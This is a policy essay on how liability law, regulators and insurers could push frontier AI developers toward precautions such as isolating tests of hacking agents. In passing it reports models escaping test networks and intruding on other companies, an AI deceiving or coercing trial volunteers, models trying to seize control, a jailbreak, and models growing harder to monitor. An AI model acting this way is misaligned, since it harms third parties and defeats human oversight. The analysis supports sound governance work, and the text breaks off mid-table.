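A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed how this weakens deterrence. Somebody with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have.

The same logic applies to a company. Suppose it has assets A and might cause harm H. It will choose the amount of safety spending, x, that makes this total as small as possible:

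x + p(x) × q × min(A, H).

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more, and q is the chance that somebody sues. The last term means the smaller of A and H. Society would want the firm to minimise x + p(x) × H, which counts the whole harm.

Suppose the developer in the invented example has $100 billion, and a court would certainly make it pay for any harm it caused. Isolation cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $100 million a year to society. The developer can lose only the $100 billion it has, so the same cut is worth 0.0001 × $100 billion, or $10 million, to the developer. Isolation costs $50 million, so the developer declines it, even if its managers believe every figure and trust the court completely.

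The yearly value of isolation to a firm depends on both its size and the size of the harm:

| What the firm can lose | Harm of $100 billion | Harm of $1 trillion | Harm of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $500 billion | $10 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $2 trillion | $10 million | $100 million | $200 million |
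| Value to society | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

For a $100 billion harm, the $100 billion developer makes the right choice, since isolation is worth less than $50 million to both the developer and society. As the harm grows, isolation becomes more valuable to society but not to that developer. The harm in the last column is roughly the cost of a million deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. In an essay for Noema, Weil wrote that a company whose system killed a million people would go bankrupt, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the harm was even greater.

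These figures assume strict liability. Shavell found the problem milder under negligence law, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability altogether. In the example, the $100 billion developer that doesn't isolate faces an expected bill of 0.0002 × $100 billion, or $20 million a year. Isolation would bring this to zero. That still falls short of $50 million, but a firm with more than $250 billion to lose would now isolate, whereas under strict liability it would need more than $500 billion. (The advantage disappears if the court charges a negligent firm only for catastrophes that isolation would have prevented.)

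This is a problem for advocates of strict liability. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. The institute argues that this would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The bill allows class actions, bans forced arbitration and gives victims six years to sue after they discover an injury. Those terms would raise q, the chance of a lawsuit, but not A.

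### What the developers could pay

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked whether developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have survived one in mid-2025, when each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but smaller start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Much of their value lay in software and staff, which are difficult to sell in a bankruptcy, and they would have had to persuade investors to put in more money just after a disaster.

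Those figures predate the cash that Anthropic would raise from its first public sale of shares, for which it published a prospectus in October 2026. But $1 trillion is fifty times the judgment that Trout considered, and Anthropic doubts that insurance would cover the difference. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate".

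Bankruptcy may weaken deterrence less than it weakens compensation, because the owners of a bankrupt company lose its whole market value, including hoped-for profits that a court can't easily turn into cash for victims. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, according to Trout. Isolation would therefore have been worth $30 million a year to its owners under strict liability and up to $60 million under negligence law, so only negligence law could have persuaded them to pay $50 million. The four technology giants were each worth more than $1 trillion and would have had reason to isolate under either rule. For a $1 trillion loss, then, a developer that has grown valuable enough may no longer be judgment-proof for the purpose of deterrence. For a $10 trillion loss, even a $2 trillion company would refuse, under either rule, to spend $500 million on isolation that was worth $1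 billion to everyone else.

Shavell considered several remedies besides compulsory insurance. A government could require a minimum level of assets, but a $1 trillion minimum would shut out developers that could easily pay for the harm they would cause others on average, $200 million a year. Courts could also hold a parent company liable, which helps if the parent has money and can control what the developer does. Criminal penalties could deter executives whose companies have too few assets for the threat of damages to deter them.

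### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. He argues that a developer should expect to pay about as much as the harm it expects to cause. Ordinary damages can't achieve this for the largest harms, because nobody could collect them. But a model that might cause a catastrophe will sometimes cause a lesser accident first, for related reasons, and the victims of that accident can sue. Weil wants the court to add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, to cover the larger risk the developer took.

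He illustrated the idea on AXRP with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer is lucky that the system's faults came to light this way, because it could not have been confident beforehand that the system would do nothing worse. If the developer ran a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction, it should pay a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy.

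Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive share, S, that each plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer could have expected to cause. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure over all compensable harms.

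In the earlier example, isolation cuts the yearly chance of a $20 million intrusion from 50% to 10%. Without isolation, N is $200 million and CT is $10 million. If intrusions are the only kind of small accident, EP equals EA. The victim of an intrusion then receives $200 million × (20 / 10), or $400 million, in punitive damages, on top of the $20 million it lost. The developer has a 50% chance of paying this each year, so its expected yearly punitive bill is $200 million, which equals the catastrophic risk it imposes on others.

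If the developer isolates, N falls to $100 million and CT to $2 million. There is now a 10% chance that an intrusion costs it $1 billion in punitive damages, so the expected cost is $100 million. Isolation therefore saves the developer $100 million in punitive damages and $8 million in ordinary damages. A firm with $100 billion that would have refused to spend $50 million on isolation now spends it, because the court charges amounts the firm can pay.

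### Obstacles in American law

The proposal would need large changes in the law. US courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer in Weil's cases might have shown neither. He told AXRP that judges were unlikely to drop this requirement on their own, though a state legislature could remove it.

A legislature could not remove the limits that the US Constitution places on such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The awards in the example are 20 and 50 times the victim's loss. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the court had upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limits how much that decision helps Weil. The court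 explained that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and it barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the case. Almost all of N is harm to such people. Weil said on AXRP that he hoped a statute would help by giving developers fair notice, but lack of notice is only part of the problem.

A limit on the multiple would also damage the formula by rewarding the developer too much for measures that make intrusions rarer without reducing the catastrophic risk. If courts capped punitive damages at nine times the victim's loss, an intrusion would cost the developer $200 million in total. Isolation would cut its expected bill from $100 million to $20 million, so isolation would still be worthwhile. But any other measure that made intrusions equally rare would save it the same $80 million, even if it did nothing about the catastrophic risk. Under the full formula,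 such a measure would save only the $8 million in ordinary damages, because the punitive award would rise as intrusions became rarer.

Even the full formula fails if the developer eliminates the small accidents, because the developer then pays nothing and the larger risk remains. Weil conceded in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers might remove the warning signs without doing much about the danger. He proposed weighting awards heavily towards accidents whose prevention also reduces the catastrophic risk. That helps when a developer causes several kinds of accident, but if there is only one kind, EP always equals EA and the weighting has no effect.

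### Proving a risk that never materialised

The plaintiff would also have to prove N. Weil suggests that outside evaluators list the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. The jury should use the estimate that a reasonable person would have made when the developer trained or released the model, without adjusting it for the accident that followed.

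In the example, suppose one side's expert puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.002% and the other side's expert puts it at 2%. The punitive award would be $40 million on the first estimate and $40 billion on the second. Weil replied on AXRP that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. The hindsight bias in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment is a reason to doubt that juries would be unbiased, since it would tend to push awards upwards.

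Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that such a noisy signal may not make developers more careful. A company that can't predict how a jury will price its risks might decide that spending on good lawyers is safer than spending on safeguards. This objection seems strong for the first few cases, but weaker afterwards if courts settle on a method and developers learn which precautions reduce the damages they owe.

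### Harm without a warning

The scheme also depends on small accidents happening, or at least on developers expecting them. AXRP host Daniel Filan worried that a highly capable model might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answered that a model might have narrow goals and not care about getting caught, or might try to seize control and fail. He thought a few such cases would be enough, and that in principle developers merely expecting them could be enough. But in *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his scheme does not work for catastrophic risks that are unlikely to give a warning.

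The intrusions of 2026 suggest that some of these risks give warning, but others may not. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon may cause no harm until the weapon works.

After human extinction nobody could sue, and a lesser disaster could still leave a country without working courts. The probability of a suit, q in Shavell's formula, is then zero. The developer's expected liability is therefore also zero, and it minimises its costs by spending nothing on care. Its managers would still have a real incentive to protect their own lives, but Weil said on AXRP that a person's own death is a small part of such a loss, so self-interest alone leads to too little caution. A government guarantee wouldn't help, because governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, as Trout notes.

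Some harms would be beyond repair even if the courts survived. A judge can't bring back the dead, or recall a stolen model once thieves have copied it. Damages may also understate such losses. Weil said on AXRP that American awards for a death tend to be lower than the figure regulators use, largely because they leave out what life was worth to the person who died. Even a developer that could pay every award in full would therefore have too little reason to prevent deaths.

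### How far a lawsuit can move the date forward

A court can also issue an injunction before the harm occurs, but the plaintiff must show more than a remote risk. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A 0.02% yearly chance of catastrophe would fail that test, even though it costs the public $200 million a year on average. State courts apply their own tests, and some weigh the size of the harm more flexibly, but a plaintiff who relies on a remote risk has a hard case in any of them.

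Near misses make the plaintiff's task easier. After several intrusions, another is no longer a remote possibility, and a judge can forbid the testing that leads to intrusions without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. If isolation is the practical way to comply, the order also halves the risk of a catastrophe. LASST's request for an injunction against OpenAI could work this way. The four nonprofits that want to freeze frontier development must persuade the court of much more, because no order against ordinary intrusions would impose that freeze.

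A near miss that injures nobody can't lead to a negligence judgment, because a negligence claim requires actual harm. The punitive damages Weil proposes require it too. If OpenAI's models had escaped their test and then done nothing, Hugging Face would have had no loss to sue over, even though containment would have failed in the same way.

The tug owners waited more than four years for their final judgment, but frontier developers replace their models within months. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction within weeks of a lawsuit, but usually has to decide before the plaintiff has obtained the company's internal records.

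## How a regulator can demand more than any developer does

A regulator can act before there is a victim or a near miss. If the law gives it the power, it can order every developer to take a precaution that none of them takes, and fine those that refuse. In the invented example, a rule requiring isolation would cost five developers $250 million a year in total and save the public $500 million. The rule would also remove the main reason for not going first, since every rival would have to spend the same $50 million.

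Most rules that now apply to frontier AI are much weaker than that. Whether a regulator can find a whole industry's safeguards inadequate depends on what kind of power it has.

### From publishing a policy to blocking a release

A regulator's mildest power is to make developers publish a safety policy and follow it. The regulator then checks each firm against that firm's own policy, so it can find only whether the firm complied.

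Lawmakers can instead impose a substantive duty, which sets what firms must achieve regardless of their own policies. To write an exact duty, such as a limit on a toxic gas, a regulator has to decide whether the industry's current practice is adequate. If the duty is vague, such as a duty to mitigate serious risks, whoever enforces it makes that decision.

Some regulators can order a firm to change a particular model, and may do so because they think its safeguards are inadequate. But the order binds only that firm, and its rivals can argue that their own models are different.

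A regulator's most forceful power is to block a release. If it does this without giving reasons, other developers learn little about which safeguards would have been enough. A release ban also doesn't affect a model that nobody plans to release, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

### The vinyl chloride limit

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. Until 1974, American factories worked to a limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) of the gas in the air. They had plenty of warning that this was dangerous, according to *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that had also decided *Hooper*. A 1949 Soviet study had found liver damage in 15 of 45 workers. Dow Chemical recommended 50 ppm in 1961, but the industry kept to 500. In January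 1973, companies learned that European experiments had produced tumours in rats at 250 ppm, and they did not tell the government's occupational health institute until July.

A year later the institute learned that three workers from one B.F. Goodrich plant had died of a liver cancer that normally struck 20 to 30 Americans a year. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed an emergency limit of 50 ppm in April 1974. Within days an industry-funded study found the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 ppm. In October OSHA set a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours, about the lowest level instruments could reliably detect.

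In *Hooper*, one tug line had already fitted radios, whereas OSHA admitted that there was no evidence of any manufacturer reducing vinyl chloride to 1 ppm. Goodrich had cut the average level in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13. OSHA's own consultant doubted that engineering could achieve the limit and thought that trying would raise the price of vinyl chloride from 7.41 to 12.71 cents a pound. A representative of Hooker Chemical testified that the company could not meet the proposed standard and keep its plants running. He predicted at least 50,000 job losses, according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such warnings.

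The manufacturers sued and lost. The statute told OSHA to protect workers as far as was "feasible", and the Second Circuit read this to allow standards that require new technology, holding that the agency "is not restricted by the status quo". It also accepted that OSHA could act before scientists had identified a safe level of exposure. Where engineering could not yet bring the air down to 1 ppm, the rule required companies to give workers respirators. This made the rule easier to defend, because companies could comply from the start.

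The industry then met the limit within 18 months, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress. Companies spent between $228 million and $278 million, about a quarter of the $1 billion that OSHA's consultant had forecast. This was partly due to a new process for stripping the gas out of the plastic, which also improved production. Nobody had foreseen the process when OSHA wrote the rule.

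With an error of that size, the developers in the invented example would estimate that isolation costs $200 million a year when it really costs $50 million. A regulator that weighed their estimate against the $100 million benefit would wrongly reject the rule. OSHA avoided this mistake because its statute required the safest limit that the industry could feasibly meet, whether or not the benefits exceeded the cost.

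The agency's confidence was sometimes misplaced. In 1978 it cut the limit for airborne lead from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, relying partly on smelting technology that was still in development. When the Office of Technology Assessment later examined lead-recycling plants, it found that the technology had made little progress. The plants had turned mainly to respirators and better hygiene, and most still exceeded even the old limit.

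Requiring isolation and live monitoring would be more like the vinyl chloride case, because developers already know how to do both. Requiring models that never attempt an intrusion would be more like the lead case, because it would depend on a discovery that might not come. An AI regulator could copy the vinyl chloride fallback by requiring isolation wherever the test allows it and live monitoring wherever it doesn't.

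American law has since become less favorable to regulators. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a similar 1 ppm limit on benzene because OSHA had not first shown that workers faced a significant risk at the existing limit of 10 ppm. OSHA at least had evidence of deaths among workers and illness in mice. If Congress set the same test for an AI regulator, the agency would have to defend a figure like the 0.02% in the example with expert estimates of an event that has never happened.

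### Keeping promises in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on the mildest power. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

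The law specifies which subjects developers must cover but not how much safety they must provide. All five firms in the example could publish frameworks that allow tests on connected networks and still comply fully. A firm that promised isolation and then skipped it might owe $1 million for a violation, a fiftieth of what it saved in a year.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised, so a company that had promised less would have had an easier defence.

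New York nearly adopted a stronger law. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that test, the state could have found every developer's safeguards inadequate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version dropped the prohibition and was largely based on California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

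These laws make it easier for outsiders to notice that every published policy omits the same precaution, but neither clearly gives the state power to make developers add it.

### The European Union's powers

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including risks that stem from a model's development. They must also give their models adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

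*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes escalating powers. The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91. If those aren't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code. It can then require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under Article 93. A company may offer commitments at that stage, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

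Article 93 expressly allows the AI Office to restrict models from the European market, although the Irish technology lawyer Barry Scannell told MLex (2026) that it can't. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of a recall. Scannell's other point, that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model over the internet, is harder to answer.

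Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same 3% applies to companies that withhold information or refuse access, although Christoph gives the ceiling for them as 1%.

That is enough to change the calculation in the invented example. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million. It would expect to save money by spending $50 million on isolation if it put the yearly chance of the maximum fine above one in twelve. The threat also works on a judgment-proof company, because the Commission can fine it before any catastrophe occurs.

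The Act offers two ways to find the whole industry's safeguards inadequate. One is Article 55, whose vague wording leaves the Commission to decide how much mitigation is enough. If the Commission ruled that testing hacking agents without isolation or live monitoring breached the article, its reasoning would apply to every developer that tested them that way.

The other concerns the code of practice, which was written with the industry's participation and which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has not. Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office and a board of member states to assess the code's adequacy and publish the result. If the AI Office finds it inadequate, the Commission may impose common rules in its place, which is an unusually direct power to reject an industry's shared norms.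 The two bodies judged the code adequate in August 2025, but they mainly asked whether it covered the Act's obligations, and a code can cover them all while demanding too little on each. They must keep monitoring whether the code achieves its aims, so the summer's incidents give them a reason to reassess it.

### What the AI Office has asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It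 asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Virkkunen later said the requests also covered whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). A regulator that asks several developers this question can learn whether they all lack the same safeguard, which an investigation of one company would not show.

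OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and sent both companies formal requests. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes.

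By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

OpenAI and Anthropic could raise a serious legal objection. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, and the incidents happened during tests. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but neither company meant to test its models on real organisations.

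The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued at greater length that the Act can apply once a company releases a system internally. This argument seems plausible when employees rely on an unreleased model for their daily work. It is weaker when a model is only being tested, because the exemption would cover almost nothing if every test counted as a release.

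Article 55 may give the Commission a stronger basis because it mentions risks from development. A developer that already sells advanced models in the EU has to assess and mitigate those risks, and the Commission could argue that this duty includes the developer's test arrangements. The argument would be easiest to make for any model in the incidents that was already on the European market, and hardest for OpenAI's research model.

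Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent escapes into the real world. Even if the Commission establishes that the Act applies after an escape, it may not apply before one. In that case, the AI Office could punish a developer for an intrusion but could not have ordered it to isolate the test beforehand, so it would act little sooner than a court. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that lawmakers will have to update the exemption if it proves so broad, and that the Commission's case-by-case approach did not give companies enough legal certainty.

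### Export controls and the American pre-release framework

The US federal government used the most forceful power first. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). By midnight Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, the R Street Institute reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June.

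Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* links the order to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. It calls the decision arbitrary because the government had used no formal tests or agreed thresholds. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic said that other companies' released models could already do what the jailbreak had shown, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. If they were right, the department either acted against one developer over a fault that several shared or acted over something that was not very dangerous, and without published criteria nobody outside the government can tell which.

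In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's side: if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreign users dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious step was to suspend access and settle the technical questions later. That is a reasonable defence of an emergency order, but it depends on those questions being settled. Lutnick ended the suspension after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. At first only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5. These terms did not specify what level of safeguards other developers would need to keep their own models available.

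An executive order earlier in June had set up a framework that lets the government review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement (HSF Kramer, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted. According to Stratfor, it did so under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

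The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only, and an October article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also called it a de facto licensing system. The description fits, since a developer that watched Anthropic lose its two best models in an evening has a strong reason to volunteer. (The White House Accord that leading developers signed in September adds further voluntary commitments.)

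A government could rule on the adequacy of a whole industry's safeguards by refusing to license any model that lacked a particular safeguard. American officials may have set such a requirement in private. A secret requirement can still change what developers do, but independent experts can't check whether it is set at the right level. A contributor to Just Security saw some promise in the executive order because it calls for a government benchmark of dangerous cyber abilities, which any mandatory system would need. The benchmark would measure how dangerous a model is, but regulators would still need a way to judge whether the model's safeguards were good enough.

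### What regulators know

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in the months before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, 2026, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds. Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced and cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who met in October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

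Access has depended on the companies too. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could not test Anthropic's Mythos model until five months after it was announced, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release. For part of the wait for Mythos, before August, the Commission could not yet compel access. It can now compel access for its own evaluations, and a company that refuses risks a fine.

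Even with full access, a regulator may judge developers by the developers' own definitions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the code of practice asks developers to justify criteria they set themselves. In one of her examples, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, treating its good behaviour in training and tests as the main safeguard. Another company might have held the model back. More technical staff would help the AI Office understand that choice, but someone would still have to decide how much monitoring is enough. Martino Lena wants the regulator to list the points where developers make such judgements and require them to explain each one, so that it can compare them.

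OSHA relied heavily on industry-funded studies when it regulated vinyl chloride, but its inspectors could also enter a factory and measure the gas. No instrument measures the probability of an AI catastrophe. An AI regulator can still check many of the precautions that affect that probability, such as keeping a test network off the internet or having someone watch the models during a test. It is therefore better equipped to find that a particular precaution is missing across the industry than to certify that the overall risk is acceptable.

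The export-control case shows that a government may also fail to use the expertise it has. The Commerce Department had an agreement with Anthropic to test the company's models before release. Yet a senior official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Industry influence and political direction

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result, because a few firms with a great deal at stake will work harder to influence the rules than millions of people who each have a little at stake. Frontier AI fits that description closely because its firms are few and rich. They also hold the information the regulator needs and employ many of the people it would like to hire.

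The fate of the American state bills is consistent with Stigler's view. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. New York then dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases. The rules that survived in both states can't be used to condemn an industry's common practice. Lobbying doesn't prove capture, though. Some opponents of SB 1047 had no stake in the large developers and sincerely worried about its effect on open models and small companies.

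The evidence on whether the industry has captured EU regulators is mixed. The European Commission calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice", and developers that sign the code can expect more trust and fewer questions. A regulator that spends months in friendly talks may come to see the industry's habits as the natural standard. But the AI Office also rejected the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered and used its formal powers to demand more, which a captured regulator would have had little reason to do.

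A regulator that is independent of developers can still be influenced by politicians. The administration that issued the June order was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision in March to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether the order was motivated by safety or hostility to the company. Politics can also make regulation more permissive. According to Just Security, President Trump withdrew an earlier draft of his executive order hours before the signing ceremony over concerns that it could slow American firms in their race with China.

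Open procedures protect against both dangers. Before OSHA set the vinyl chloride limit, it published a proposal, held eight days of hearings and took evidence from companies, unions and scientists. It then gave written reasons, and a court checked them against a 4,000-page record. Chemical companies could see why they had lost, and unions could have seen if OSHA had given in to the companies. Developers have legitimate security reasons to keep some details of their models out of such a record, but those reasons rarely justify keeping a regulator's criteria secret.

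### Rules that freeze and rules that come late

Critics of regulation worry that rules will stay in force after the facts behind them have changed, and OSHA's record supports this concern. The agency issued only about two dozen major health standards in its first 25 years, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1989 it tried to update its exposure limits for 428 substances at once, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. Many American workplaces therefore still operate under limits from around 1970.

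An isolation rule could become outdated even faster. If future models could escape any test network, firms would keep paying for isolation because the law required it, and might stop looking for something better.

Defenders of regulation reply that a good rule sets a result and leaves the method to the firms. OSHA limited the amount of gas in the air without telling companies how to meet the limit, so they were free to adopt the stripping process when it appeared. This approach works less well for AI. A regulator could ban unauthorised intrusions and count them, but it can't set an enforceable limit on the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe because nobody can measure compliance. For the largest risks, it will often have to require a specific precaution, and then the objection that rules freeze methods in place is a serious one.

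The complaint about lateness is equally valid in Europe. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission had to wait two years for its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The drafters exempted testing before anyone had seen a model break out of a test and attack another company. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation.

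Regulators can be much quicker when the law lets them. OSHA imposed an emergency limit on vinyl chloride less than eleven weeks after Goodrich's report, and a permanent limit about six months later. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic within hours, but at that speed it offered no public evidence and no standard that other firms could follow.

OSHA's emergency limit also expired after six months, which forced the agency to gather evidence and decide again. A similar temporary rule would suit agent testing. After the disclosures of July 2026, a regulator with the power to do so could have required every developer to isolate its hacking tests or monitor them live for six months. It could have used that time to find out how much isolation cost and how much less realistic it made the tests. Developers would object that they had already begun to tighten their tests voluntarily, but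 only some had, and a rule would have bound the rest as well. American regulators would need a clear statute and good evidence for such a rule, since courts have blocked several of OSHA's emergency rules, including one on asbestos in 1984.

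## What an insurer's price or refusal says about safeguards

Private insurers can also judge a danger before it causes harm, and they need no new law to do it. They lose money if they judge badly, so they have a reason to be realistic. If insurers charge every frontier developer a high price, or refuse to cover any of them, the reason may be that they find the industry's safeguards inadequate. But there can be other reasons, and those explain most of what insurers have done about AI so far.

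### How an insurer builds a premium

A premium starts with the expected loss, counting only what the insurer itself would pay. The insurer then adds three charges:

premium = expected loss + uncertainty charge + capital charge + running costs.

Suppose the developer in the invented example buys a policy that pays up to $2 billion if its tests cause the trillion-dollar catastrophe. Without isolation, the yearly chance of that is 0.02%, so the insurer's average payout would be $400,000 a year. With isolation, it would be $200,000.

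The capital charge is likely to be much larger than the expected loss. The insurer must be able to pay $2 billion in any year, and investors want a return for risking their money. If the insurer set aside the whole sum and investors wanted an extra 5% a year, the charge would be $100 million. Insurers can reduce the charge by using the same capital to back many unrelated policies, because they seldom have to pay out on all of them at once. Even if this cut the charge to $10 million, it would still be 25 times the expected loss.

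Insurers also charge more when they don't trust the estimate. In the early 1990s Howard Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed underwriters, the people who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price. The underwriters wanted more money to cover the same expected loss when experts disagreed about how likely a loss was.

A high premium is therefore weak evidence of poor safeguards. If the developer in the example halved the danger and the other charges stayed the same, its premium would fall by less than 2%.

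The $200,000 discount would also be misleading about the value of isolation, because the insurer, though it has priced its own share of the risk perfectly, bears only $2 billion of a $1 trillion loss. A manager who compared the discount with the $50 million cost would conclude that isolation cost 250 times what it was worth, although it saves society $100 million a year. The discount alone would cover the cost only if the policy paid up to $500 billion. By comparison, Trout puts the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers, the capital they hold against unexpected losses, at about $1.1 trillion.

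Cover for ordinary intrusions would reward isolation more than cover for the catastrophe. Isolation also saves an average of $8 million a year by preventing intrusions that cost $20 million each, and an insurer could take that saving off the premium. This discount would be forty times the one for the catastrophe, so a sensible insurer would concentrate on intrusions.

### What makes a risk insurable

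Insurers won't cover some risks at any price a customer would pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why with six criteria condensed from an older list. The table gives the paper's scores for a chatbot's false answers and for the failure of a model that many businesses use. The last column applies the same criteria to the invented catastrophe.

| Criterion | A chatbot's false answers | Failure of a widely used model | The invented catastrophe |
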